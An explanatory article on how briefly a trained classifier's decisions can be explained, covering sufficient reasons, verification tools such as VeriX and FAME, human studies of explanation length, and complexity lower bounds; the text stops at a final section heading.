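# Whether a learned classifier can be explained briefly, and what other forms of explanation exist

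## What an explanation of a classifier is and how short it should be

A classifier is a function that assigns one of finitely many labels to each input. A spam filter has two labels, while a program that recognises scenes in photographs may have several hundred. Most classifiers in use today are trained on data, and they can be decision trees, neural networks or models that compute probabilities. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI* treats them all as functions from inputs to labels, regardless of how they work internally, and explaining a decision means saying why a particular input gets its label. The values that make up an input are its features, such as the income level on a loan form or the brightness of one pixel in an image.

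A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as a lender's refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats all applicants needs a global explanation.

Explanations also differ in whether they are true. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, and plausible if it fits what readers already believe. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one image classifier twice by the same method, using a different collection of annotated photographs each time to work out which objects mattered to it. For the label "hockey arena", one explanation listed grandstands, goals and ice rinks, while the other listed playthings and roads. The first list is much more plausible, but that is no evidence that it is more faithful.

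### A small loan classifier

Suppose a lender uses a classifier with five yes/no features. Training on past loans has given each feature a number of points, and the lender approves any applicant who scores 5 or more.

| Feature | Points for "yes" | One applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 | no |
| No past defaults | 2 | yes |
| Low debt | 2 | yes |
| Long-held account | 1 | no |
| Owns home | 1 | no |

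This applicant scores 4, and the lender refuses the loan. Why?

The applicant's lack of a steady income, a long-held account and a home is enough to guarantee the refusal. Those three features carry 5 of the 9 available points, so anyone who lacks all three can score at most 4, and the applicant's clean repayment record and low debt make no difference. All three are needed, because an applicant who lacked only the income and the account could still score 5 and get the loan. A loan officer might give the lack of a steady income as the reason, but someone who lacks only that scores 6 and gets the loan.

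### Sufficient reasons

A set of features that settles a decision in this way is a sufficient reason. To define it exactly, number the features 1 to *n*, write *f* for the classifier and *v* for the input, and let *S* be a set of features. Then *S* is a sufficient reason for the decision *f*(*v*) if

for every input *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*).

This condition is demanding because "every" includes combinations of values that no real applicant would have, and a single such combination with a different label disqualifies *S*. The strictness also makes a sufficient reason faithful by definition. Some methods relax the condition and require only that the label hold with high probability.

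The size of a sufficient reason is the number of features in it. A reason is minimal if dropping any one feature means the rest no longer guarantee the decision. It is minimum-size if no other sufficient reason for the same decision has fewer features. Every minimum-size reason is minimal, but a minimal reason can be larger than the minimum size. For example, an applicant with a "yes" on all five features scores 9 points, and the lender approves them. No defaults, low debt and home ownership together make 5 points, which guarantees approval, and no two of them are enough, so that reason is minimal. But steady income and no defaults also make 5 points, with only two features. This applicant has five minimal reasons, two with two features and three with three. A procedure that removes features until it can remove no more may stop at any of the five.

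In the theory of computation, the size of the smallest sufficient reason for an input is called the input's certificate complexity. Two features are enough for 24 of the loan classifier's 32 possible applicants. The other eight, including the refused applicant, need three.

Darwiche uses "sufficient reason" only for minimal sets, which other researchers call abductive or prime-implicant explanations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, call any set that determines the label a "weak" abductive explanation and drop "weak" when the set is minimal. The wider usage, in which a sufficient reason need not be minimal, is more useful when the length of an explanation is in dispute.

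A global explanation has no such obvious unit of size. A score table with five weights and a threshold can state the lender's whole policy. Five rules can also state it, each naming a combination of features that guarantees approval, and together they mention features thirteen times. A list of every applicant and outcome takes 32 rows. All three describe the same function without error. Researchers count lines, symbols or bits, or the length of the shortest program that computes the function, and the size they get depends on the language they allow.

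Vocabulary matters for local explanations too. Darwiche gives the example of a neural network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 pixels. For one image of a 0, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, because the network labels any image with those three pixels white as 0, whatever the other pixels are. This explanation is exact and very short, but a reader learns little from it about how the network recognizes a 0. Canizales and colleagues address this sort of problem by replacing pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". Their explanations are short, but their length now depends on a list of concepts that somebody had to choose.

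### Where the exact approach came from

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced the minimal sufficient reason as an explanation of a classifier's decisions. They were concerned with decisions such as rejected loans, failed university applications and recommendations for surgery, where people ask "why?" to assign blame or responsibility. They started from the fact that a classifier that computes probabilities still specifies a definite function from features to yes or no. They translated that function into a decision diagram, a branching chart, and used logic to derive the reasons from it. Their introduction asks for the smallest set of features that makes the others irrelevant. Their formal definition requires only a minimal set, meaning one that is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed, and they point out that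 reasons for the same decision can differ in length.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, extended the idea to any model that can be written as constraints for an automated solver, including neural networks. They objected that most existing methods were heuristic and gave no guarantee of how close their explanations came to the shortest possible. They measured an explanation's quality by the number of features in it. They wanted minimum-size explanations but expected minimal ones to be more practical because they are much easier to compute. Their reason for preferring small explanations was that these are "generally accepted as easier for human decision makers to understand".

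That is a claim about readers, and it is possible to test it.

### How much a reader can use

The limit people usually cite for the length of an explanation is seven items, from Miller's (1956) *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller reviewed experiments on judgment and memory, not on explanations. In some, people identified a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone, by giving it a number. Listeners never confused two or three tones but often confused five or more. Averaged over pitch, loudness, saltiness and other qualities, people could distinguish about 6.5 levels. In other experiments, people heard a list once and could repeat about nine binary digits or about five short words. Miller counted these items in "chunks", meaning familiar units, and a chunk can hold a lot of information. One experimenter practised renaming groups of binary digits until he could repeat about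 40 digits in a row. Miller thought the limits on judgment and memory should not be treated as the same limit, and he suspected that the shared seven was a coincidence.

Later work has also questioned the figure for memory. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, a 2014 paper on working memory, reports the psychologist Cowan's estimate of 4 ± 1 items when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) were still running experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. People can also look back at a written explanation, so they don't have to hold all of it in memory. Memory research gives some reason to expect longer explanations to be harder to follow, but we cannot tell from it how much harder.

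Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how the length of an explanation affects people's ability to use it in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the 452 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants saw a set of rules describing a fictional alien's tastes in food or its medical treatment, along with some observations and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The rules were about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had two, six or ten lines. Each extra line added between 3 and 4 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from two lines to ten added about half a minute. Accuracy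 fell slightly as the rule sets got longer.

A year later, largely the same team ran a larger study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367. It added two tasks: working out a suitable recommendation from the rules, and judging whether a change to one observation would alter the verdict on a given recommendation. This time an extra line added only about 1 second to people's response time, while a newly defined concept added about 6. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. Oddly, as in the first study, readers were faster when a compound condition appeared in full wherever it applied than when the rules named it and defined it on a separate line. The gap was 8 to 13 seconds. An explanation that uses a definition to save symbols can therefore take longer to use, which is a problem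 for measuring explanations by their number of symbols.

These results describe careful readers who could already do the task. Both studies told participants to put accuracy before speed, and both dropped people who failed the practice questions, which removed more than half of the participants in the second study. Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit would turn the delays into errors. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves, to resemble what a learning system might produce. The length experiments stopped at ten lines, so they measure the effect of each added line but don't establish a maximum length.

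Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a ceiling of 32 concepts per explanation. They explained a scene classifier with weighted lists of visible things, in which a bed counts towards "bedroom" and a coffee table counts against it. Their 125 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each went through ten photographs. Most were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on their group, and ticked the ones they could see. One group saw example images instead of concepts.

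| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct prediction of the classifier's label, out of four | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

As the lists grew, people took longer and missed more concepts, yet the predictions based on the concepts they ticked hardly changed. Recognition fell most between 8 and 16 concepts and showed no distinct change at 32, the longest list participants worked through. The ceiling of 32 is based on a separate question about which length people preferred, not on their performance. When shown how often explanations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the classifier, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The researchers add that developers hunting for bugs might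 well accept longer explanations than the general public.

A longer explanation can also be better. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people sometimes found larger models easier to understand, and one in which more complete explanations helped users of a recommendation system correctly understand how it worked. But they also cite an experiment on house prices in which people had more trouble predicting the output of a model with a longer explanation.

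This evidence suggests that readers can use ten rules and can tolerate a few dozen concepts, though they read them slowly. A thousand items of any kind is very probably too many. None of these experiments showed readers a sufficient reason, so applying the numbers to one requires some extrapolation. The refused applicant's three features are easily few enough by any of these measures.

### The question

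An exact explanation always exists. For a single decision, *S* can include all the features, and the condition then holds trivially because only *v* itself agrees with *v* on every feature. For the whole model, an exact description is the model itself. Darwiche notes a similar triviality between these two cases. A formula that describes every input with a given label correctly explains why any one of them got that label, but the explanation is the same for all of them.

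So only the length of the explanation is in doubt. For a local explanation, the question is whether the decision of a classifier *f* on an input *v* has a sufficient reason with at most *k* features. For a global explanation, it is whether a set of rules or a program of at most *s* symbols, written in a fixed language, gives the same output as *f* on every input. For the loan classifier, *k* = 3 is enough for every applicant, but *k* = 2 is not enough for the one the lender refused. When a classifier has hundreds of features, the definition allows even the smallest sufficient reason to include nearly all of them.

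## Computing the features that settle a decision

Anyone who can check whether a set of features guarantees a decision can also find a minimal sufficient reason. They start with all the features and drop every one the guarantee can do without. This procedure is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Take a feature not yet tested and free it, so that it can have any value. Features freed earlier stay free.
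3. Check whether some combination of values for the free features changes the label.
4. If one does, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. If none does, leave it free.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no untested features remain. The features that are still fixed are the explanation.

The lender refuses anyone who scores 4 or less, so a feature of the refused loan applicant can be allowed to vary only if the highest score still possible is at most 4.

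| Feature freed | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 7 | keep |
| No past defaults | 4 | free |
| Low debt | 4 | free |
| Long-held account | 5 | keep |
| Owns home | 5 | keep |

After five checks, income, account and home remain, the same three features found earlier by adding up points. One pass is always enough, because if freeing a feature could change the label when few others were free, it still can when more are free.

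The order of the checks can affect the answer. For the applicant with a "yes" on all five features, who scores 9, a feature can go free only if the lowest possible score stays at 5 or more. Working down the table, income goes free first (the score could fall to 6), no defaults and low debt have to stay, the account goes free, and home ownership stays. That leaves three features. Working up the table, home ownership, the account and low debt go free, which leaves only income and no defaults. Of the 120 possible orders, 68 leave two features and 52 leave three.

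### Checking a neural network

Each check takes a little addition with a score table but is harder with a neural network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. To run a check, a program writes four kinds of constraints: the fixed inputs keep their values, the free inputs stay within their ranges, every neuron's output follows its equation, and some other label scores higher than the original one. An automated solver then searches for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they describe an input with a different label, so the feature must stay fixed. If it proves that there are none, the feature can be left free.

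The difficulty comes from replacing negative sums with zero, which gives every neuron two cases, on and off. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations of cases. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) ran the deletion algorithm on image classifiers, using a solver built for neural networks. They note that earlier exact work had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, which told two digits apart. They tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and on a collection of German traffic signs. Computing an explanation took about 3 minutes for a digit and 14 minutes for a sign. Explanations contained 181 pixels on average for digits and 357 for signs.

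One of their explanations, for a handwritten 2, includes part of the white stroke and some black background pixels. If some of those background pixels were white, the network might label the image 0 or 3. An exact explanation of an image therefore has to cover what is absent as well as what is present, which is one reason the sets are large.

A solver can also run out of time before it finds an answer. The algorithm then keeps the feature, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exact solver with a faster one that often returns no answer, the average explanation for digit images grew from 181 pixels to 331.

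### Explanations that hold only near the input

These sizes come with a weaker guarantee than the one in the definition of a sufficient reason. VeriX lets each free pixel move only a small distance ε from its original brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A set *S* then has to satisfy this condition:

for every input *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, and |*x*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ| ≤ ε for all other *i*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*).

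With ε = 1 this is the original definition. The digit experiments used ε = 0.05, so a black pixel could turn very dark grey but never white. An explanation like this covers sensor noise or a slight change in lighting. It does not cover an extra pen stroke. (The loan classifier has no such version, since there is nothing close to "yes" except "yes".)

Wu and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that allowing every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic. Most arrangements of 784 pixels look like static, and few users care how a digit classifier labels static. But the explanation can depend on the choice of ε. For one handwritten 0, every pixel could vary within ε = 0.01 without changing the prediction, so the explanation was empty. At larger values, the explanation included some pixels. Any set that works for a large ε also works for a smaller one, so the smallest possible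 set never shrinks as ε grows. The sizes measured at 0.05 therefore probably understate what the full definition would require.

### Choosing the order and testing in batches

VeriX tries to free the least important pixels first, because the order affects the size of the explanation. It ranks pixels by changing each one in turn and measuring how much the network's confidence moves. Explanations for digits averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

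*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that takes ε into account when ranking pixels. For each pixel, it computes a guaranteed minimum for the predicted label's score when only that pixel varies within ε. Pixels with the highest minimum come first, since changing them lowers the score least. On traffic signs, this cut the average explanation from 529 pixels to 334 for one network and from 569 to 356 for another. On digits the reduction was only about 4 or 5 per cent, and the researchers suspect that those explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

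VeriX+ also saves time by testing pixels in batches. It lets half of the remaining pixels vary together, and if the label cannot change, that one check excludes them all from the explanation. Otherwise it splits the half and tries again. The final set is the same as if it had tested the pixels one at a time in the same order. On one digit network, batching cut the time per explanation from about 400 seconds to 46. Batching helps less when more pixels matter. When nearly all of them do, most batches fail and the method can need more checks than testing pixels one at a time.

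VeriX+ also saves time by choosing the order in which the solver checks the other labels. To show that an image classified as a 2 must stay a 2, the solver has to rule out the nine other digits. VeriX+ starts with the digit the network ranks second, because a check that is going to fail will usually fail there.

For one digit network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network's label was correct and 399 when it was wrong, which is when people may want an explanation most. They suggest treating a large explanation as a warning that the label may be wrong.

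### Freeing many pixels at once

Even with batches, VeriX+ needs an exact answer from the solver at every step. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on calculations that take less compute. It first had to address the problem that two features may each be safe to free alone but not together. For the approved loan applicant, freeing income leaves a score of at least 6, and freeing the no-defaults feature leaves at least 7, but freeing both could lower the score to 4 and lose the applicant the loan.

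FAME handles this by giving each pixel a cost. Let *c* be the predicted label and *i* a rival. The method computes a linear function of the pixels that is never less than the rival's lead, *f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*_c(*x*). At the original image this function has some value *b*ᵢ, which is negative if the bound is tight enough to be useful. Freeing pixel *j* can raise it by at most a known amount *c*ᵢⱼ. A whole set *A* of pixels can therefore go free together if

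*b*ᵢ + Σ *c*ᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival *i*, with the sum running over all *j* in *A*.

Each rival label thus has a budget of −*b*ᵢ, and the task is to fit as many pixels as possible within all the budgets. Solving this exactly is slow when there are many labels. FAME instead repeatedly adds the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. On average, a single round of this came within nine pixels of the best possible result.

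The bounds become loose when many pixels vary at once. FAME therefore works in rounds, allowing only a limited number of further pixels to vary and recomputing the bounds after freeing each batch. On one digit-recognition network, this reduced the average size of the set from 190 pixels to 122. A final run of VeriX+ with the exact solver removed a few more.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the full procedure with VeriX+ alone on four small networks. They set ε to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Each neuron in a fully connected network takes input from the whole previous layer, while a convolutional network scans the image in small patches.

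| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

FAME's sets are smaller on three of the networks and larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network. It is hard to say how much smaller, because the VeriX+ paper reports averages of 180 and 101 pixels for the two digit networks, well below the 280 and 160 in this table, although Boumazouza and colleagues say they used the same networks and the same ε. By those earlier figures, VeriX+ alone produces smaller sets than FAME on digits.

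These networks are also tiny by current standards. The fully connected digit network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the traffic-sign networks distinguish only ten kinds of sign. The largest network in the FAME experiments has seven layers with weights and classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. The exact method ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME's repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, while the full procedure reportedly freed only 241. Even the better result leaves about 548 pixels fixed, with ε below 0.01.

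A few hundred pixels are easier to take in than a few hundred rules, because a reader can see them all at once as a coloured patch on the image. But none of these experiments asked anyone to use the explanations. Wu and colleagues list usefulness to people, not just size, among the things they want to measure next.

### Formulas in place of sets

A sufficient reason fixes some features at their exact values and lets the rest vary independently, so it cannot express a relation between features, such as one staying below the sum of two others, even if the network computes that relation. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, September 2026) allows an explanation to be any logical formula that guarantees the label.

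They illustrate their method with a toy network that has three inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, each between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), any two of the three values form a minimal sufficient reason. A formula can cover more inputs. The label is the same whenever *x*₂ ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₃ and 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ > 0, which includes inputs that differ from (1, 1, 3) in all three values.

To get such a formula, the method first uses a solver to prove that this input cannot have any other label. It then uses Craig interpolation to extract from the proof a more general condition that the input meets and that still rules out the other labels. This takes one call to the solver instead of one per feature. For deep networks, the method can also fix neurons in the on or off state they have for the input, and add conditions to the formula that keep them in that state. This removes many of the cases that slow the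 solver.

The method worked on networks of up to 14 layers with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. An earlier version that encoded the whole network directly could not handle more than four layers on a heart-attack dataset. VeriX was much slower on the image networks but slightly faster on the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features.

The drawback is the length of the formulas, which Kolárik and colleagues report can reach tens or hundreds of megabytes for one decision, against a few kilobytes for VeriX. A 14-layer network of this kind for traffic signs has fewer than 200,000 weights, which fill less than a megabyte in the usual 4-byte format. An explanation of a single decision can therefore be more than a hundred times as long as the network. The researchers reply that other programs can interpret the formula for a reader, for example by computing in a few seconds how far each pixel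 of a digit can darken while the guarantee still holds. The resulting picture may well be useful, but it only summarizes the explanation.

### Finding the smallest set

Everything so far aims at minimal sets. How much harder it is to find a minimum-size set depends on the kind of classifier.

Computing these features is easy for a linear model, which adds up points as the lender does. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) adapts an earlier method that starts with every feature free and works out how much fixing each one would improve the worst possible score. It then fixes features, largest improvement first, until the free ones can no longer change the decision. For the applicant with five "yes" answers, the worst score is 0 and the improvements are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Fixing income and one of the 2-point features raises the worst score to 5, which is enough to settle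 the decision. No smaller set can work, because the method uses the largest improvements first. The running time grows only as *n* log *n* for *n* features, and most of it is spent on sorting.

This no longer works if the model changes slightly. Suppose the lender sends borderline scores to a loan officer. An explanation of a borderline case has to include features that keep the score from rising too high or falling too low, and the feature that helps most with one may do little for the other. Fernandes and Rocha treat this as an integer programming problem, which is NP-hard in general. Solving it took about 0.17 seconds on images of 784 pixels, so the problem can still be manageable for the models people use.

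For decision trees, finding a minimum-size reason can be much harder than finding a minimal one. A set of features is quick to check by following every branch that agrees with the fixed features and seeing whether they all end in the same label, so the deletion algorithm is quick too. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) lists finding one minimal reason among the tasks that are tractable for decision trees but, unless P = NP, not for random forests, boosted trees or neural networks with yes/no inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that deciding whether a tree's decision has a sufficient reason of at most *k* features is NP-complete. There may be an enormous number of sets to check, even though each check is quick.

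For neural networks, both parts are hard. Barceló and colleagues showed that the same question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Roughly, this means the search would remain hard even if a solver could answer every check instantly. These are worst-case results, so they do not prove that any particular network is hard to explain. But they help explain why VeriX, VeriX+ and FAME all compute minimal sets rather than the smallest ones.

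A minimal set still guarantees the decision, and no feature can be dropped from it, but it may be much longer than the shortest sufficient set. The gap can be as large as the number of features allows. For example, a lender might score applicants on 100 yes/no features, with a "yes" worth 99 points on one feature and 1 point on each of the others, and approve anyone with at least 99 points. For an applicant with a "yes" on everything, the 99-point feature is a sufficient reason by itself. But if the deletion algorithm frees that feature first, it has to keep the other 99.

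Another drawback is that a decision can have several minimal reasons. In the five-feature example, no feature appears in all of the approved applicant's minimal reasons, so a lender who would rather not mention income can test it first and get an exact explanation that omits it.

A long minimal explanation therefore doesn't show that the decision is complicated. FAME left 333 features for an average traffic sign, and the decision could change if any one of them varied while the others stayed fixed. A different set of ten features might also settle the decision, and ruling that out requires a separate proof that no small set is sufficient.

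## Proving that no short explanation exists

Proving that a short explanation exists only requires producing one, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every candidate. An image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels to consider. For some classifiers, a simple argument rules them all out at once.

### Single decisions

The easiest method is to consider changing one feature at a time. If changing a feature by itself would change the label, every sufficient reason has to include that feature. The refused applicant would have got the loan with just a steady income, a long-held account or a home, so the three-feature reason found earlier is the shortest possible.

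An input's certificate complexity is the size of its smallest sufficient reason. Researchers summarize it for a whole classifier by taking either the average or the maximum over all inputs. For the loan classifier, the average is 2.25 and the maximum is 3.

Parity is the classifier that checks whether the number of "yes" features is odd. Changing any one feature changes the label, so every sufficient reason includes all the features. With 100 features, someone who knows 99 of them still can't tell the label.

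Explaining a majority vote takes about half of the features. Suppose the label is "yes" when at least 51 of 101 features are "yes". If an input has exactly 51, changing any of them would change the label, so the explanation must include them all. If all 101 features are "yes", no single change affects the label, but the smallest explanation still has 51 features, because fixing only 50 would leave 51 free, and those could all be "no". Changing one feature at a time can therefore fail to show how long an explanation has to be.

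### When most decisions have short approximate reasons

An explanation can be shorter if it allows some exceptions. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, look for sets of features that nearly determine a decision. Fixing those features and choosing the rest at random changes the label with probability at most ε.

Their theorem assumes that all features are yes/no and that every combination of values is equally likely. Let *C* be the average certificate complexity of the classifier. For all but a small share η of inputs, their algorithm finds an approximate reason whose size is at most a polynomial in *C*, 1/ε and 1/η. This bound does not depend on the total number of features, *n*. If a classifier has a million features but a small *C*, most of its decisions still have approximate reasons of limited size, and the algorithm can find them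 in a reasonable time using only queries to the classifier.

The proof uses decision trees. Each path from the top of a tree to a label lists the features tested along the way, and those features are a sufficient reason for the label, so a tree with short paths has a short reason for every label it gives. The mathematician Clifford Smyth proved a rough converse, that if *C* is small, some tree with fairly short paths agrees with the classifier on nearly all inputs. That tree may be far too large to write out, since a tree 40 questions deep can have about a trillion paths. But explaining one decision takes only one path, and the algorithm builds that path without the rest of the tree. At each step it adds the feature that, once fixed, most reduces the chance that random changes to the other features would alter the label.

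The bound is very loose. Smyth's theorem squares *C* and the analysis of the algorithm then cubes the result, so the bound grows as the sixth power of *C*. No reason can have more than *n* features, so the bound is useful only if *C*⁶ is well below *n*. With a million features, *C* would have to be under 10, even ignoring the error terms. For parity *C* is *n*, and for a majority vote it is about *n*/2, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for either. For the loan classifier, which has only five features, the formula gives a bound of about 10⁵⁹ features when ε and η are both 0.1. The theorem describes how the size of explanations grows as features are added, and the algorithm may do much better than the bound in practice.

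An empty guarantee doesn't prove that no short approximate reasons exist. Majority decisions have approximate reasons much smaller than half the features. Parity decisions have none, because with 99 of 100 features fixed and the last one random, the number of "yes" features is as likely to be odd as even.

The other weakness is the assumption that inputs are uniformly random combinations of values. Real loan applicants and photographs are nothing like this. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, regard this as a significant shortcoming and look instead for exact reasons that hold for every input. They succeed for monotone classifiers, such as the loan classifier, in which changing a "no" to a "yes" can never turn an approval into a refusal. If *k* is the largest certificate complexity over all inputs, their algorithm finds a sufficient reason of at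 most *k* features, and the number of queries it needs grows as *k*⁸ log *n*.

For monotone classifiers, the deletion algorithm also never returns a reason with more than *k* features. An applicant who has only the "yes" features in a minimal reason for an approval needs all of them to be approved, so there can't be more than *k*. This is why no minimal reason for the loan classifier has more than three features. But *k* can be as large as 99 for the lender who gave 99 points to one feature and 1 point to each of 99 others, because an applicant with only the 1-point features needs every one of them.

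Neural networks are not monotone in general, which makes the search much harder. The 2022 paper proves that without monotonicity, any method that only queries the classifier needs at least about 2ᵏ queries in the worst case. Even if every decision has a reason of at most 60 features, finding one could take around 10¹⁸ queries, so a failed search is weak evidence that no short reason exists.

### Whole models written as rules

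The five rules that state the lender's whole policy approve anyone who has one of these combinations:

- a steady income and no past defaults
- a steady income and low debt
- a steady income, a long-held account and a home
- no past defaults, low debt and a long-held account
- no past defaults, low debt and a home

No shorter list gives the same decisions. An applicant with a steady income and low debt but nothing else scores exactly 5, so any rule that approves them has to include both features, and a rule that also required a home would not cover them. The same argument applies to the other four combinations, so each combination needs its own rule.

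A majority vote works the same way. With 11 features, any six "yes" values guarantee the label, and each of the 462 ways to choose six needs its own rule. With 21 features, it takes 352,716 rules.

Parity over n features is worse because it needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. A rule that left out a feature would cover both odd and even inputs, so each rule has to include every feature and covers only one input. Half of the 2ⁿ inputs are odd, and each of those needs its own rule.

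| Classifier | Features needed to settle one decision | Rules needed for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Loan classifier, 5 features | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| Majority of 11 | 6 | 462 |
| Majority of 21 | 11 | 352,716 |
| Parity of 11 | 11 | 1,024 |
| Parity of 21 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

For a majority vote among 21 features, a local explanation is far shorter than a global one. Any one decision can be explained with 11 features, and that explanation is not much longer than the rule sets people handled in experiments. Explaining the whole classifier this way takes 352,716 rules, which is more than anyone will read.

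These numbers depend heavily on what a rule can contain. Suppose rules can define new concepts for later rules to use. For parity, the first definition could be "exactly one of the first two features is yes", which takes two rules. Each further feature adds one definition and two rules. For 100 features, that makes 99 definitions and 198 rules instead of 2⁹⁹ rules. Lage and colleagues found that new definitions slow readers down, but a person can still read 198 rules.

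The saving depends on stacking definitions many layers deep. Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, gives a computer-checked proof of Johan Håstad's theorem that if a formula for parity has at most *d* alternating layers of "and" and "or", its size grows at least exponentially in the (*d* − 1)th root of *n*. An ordinary list of rules has two layers, so its size is exponential in *n*. With a third layer, the size is exponential in the square root of *n*. If the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of *n*, a formula of manageable size is enough, and Wesonga constructs one.

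A computer program is even shorter. It can count the "yes" features and check whether the total is odd, and a small change makes it compute a majority vote instead. So a proof that parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules applies only to lists of rules, and doesn't show that parity is hard to explain.

Allowing a few mistakes shortens the rule list for majority much more than for parity. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) describes a list that matches a majority vote on all but a small, fixed share of inputs and whose length is exponential only in the square root of *n*. For parity, *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) cites a 1997 result by Boppana and Håstad showing that even a list correct on 99% of inputs needs at least 2^(*n*/16) rules.

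Another possible language is a list of labelled examples, which can give the longest explanations of all. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many examples would identify a model to someone who knows only what kind of model it is. It studies networks of threshold gates, which add up points and compare the total with a cutoff. The loan classifier is a single threshold gate. One extra gate can reverse the label of one particular input, so a reader who thinks the lender's model might have two gates can't rule out a hidden exception until they have seen the decisions for all 32 applicants.

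### Explanations in any language

If an explanation can be in any language, the natural measure of its length is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a classifier *f*, written *K*(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same label as *f* for every input. Switching programming languages changes *K*(*f*) by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with an interpreter for the other language.

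A counting argument proves that some classifiers have no short program. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. A complete table of labels takes one bit for each input, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers. There are fewer than 2^(*k*+1) programs of at most *k* bits, and each computes at most one classifier. So fewer than one classifier in a thousand has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the full table. For almost all classifiers, no exact explanation in any language is much shorter than the table.

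A similar count works for single decisions. Suppose someone labels every input by flipping a coin. A set of 16 of the 20 features settles a decision only if all 16 inputs that share those feature values have the same label. The probability that the other 15 inputs match the original's label by chance is 1 in 32,768. There are 4,845 ways to choose the 16 features, so the probability that at least one choice works is below 15%. On average, then, more than 85% of the decisions need at least 17 of the 20 features.

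But a trained classifier is not a random choice from all possible functions, partly because it has to fit in a file. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that networks of *s* threshold gates can compute at most 2^O(*s*(*n* + *s*)²) different functions, where the O allows for a constant factor. With 100 features and 100 gates, the exponent is around 4 million, compared with about 10³⁰ for all possible functions of 100 features. Every such network therefore has a description vastly shorter than its table of labels, though 4 million bits is still much too long for a person.

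Training also favours functions that fit patterns in data, and these may have much shorter descriptions than the weights do, though how much shorter is unknown. So the counting argument proves that almost all possible classifiers have no short explanation, but it doesn't show this for any particular classifier in use.

### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

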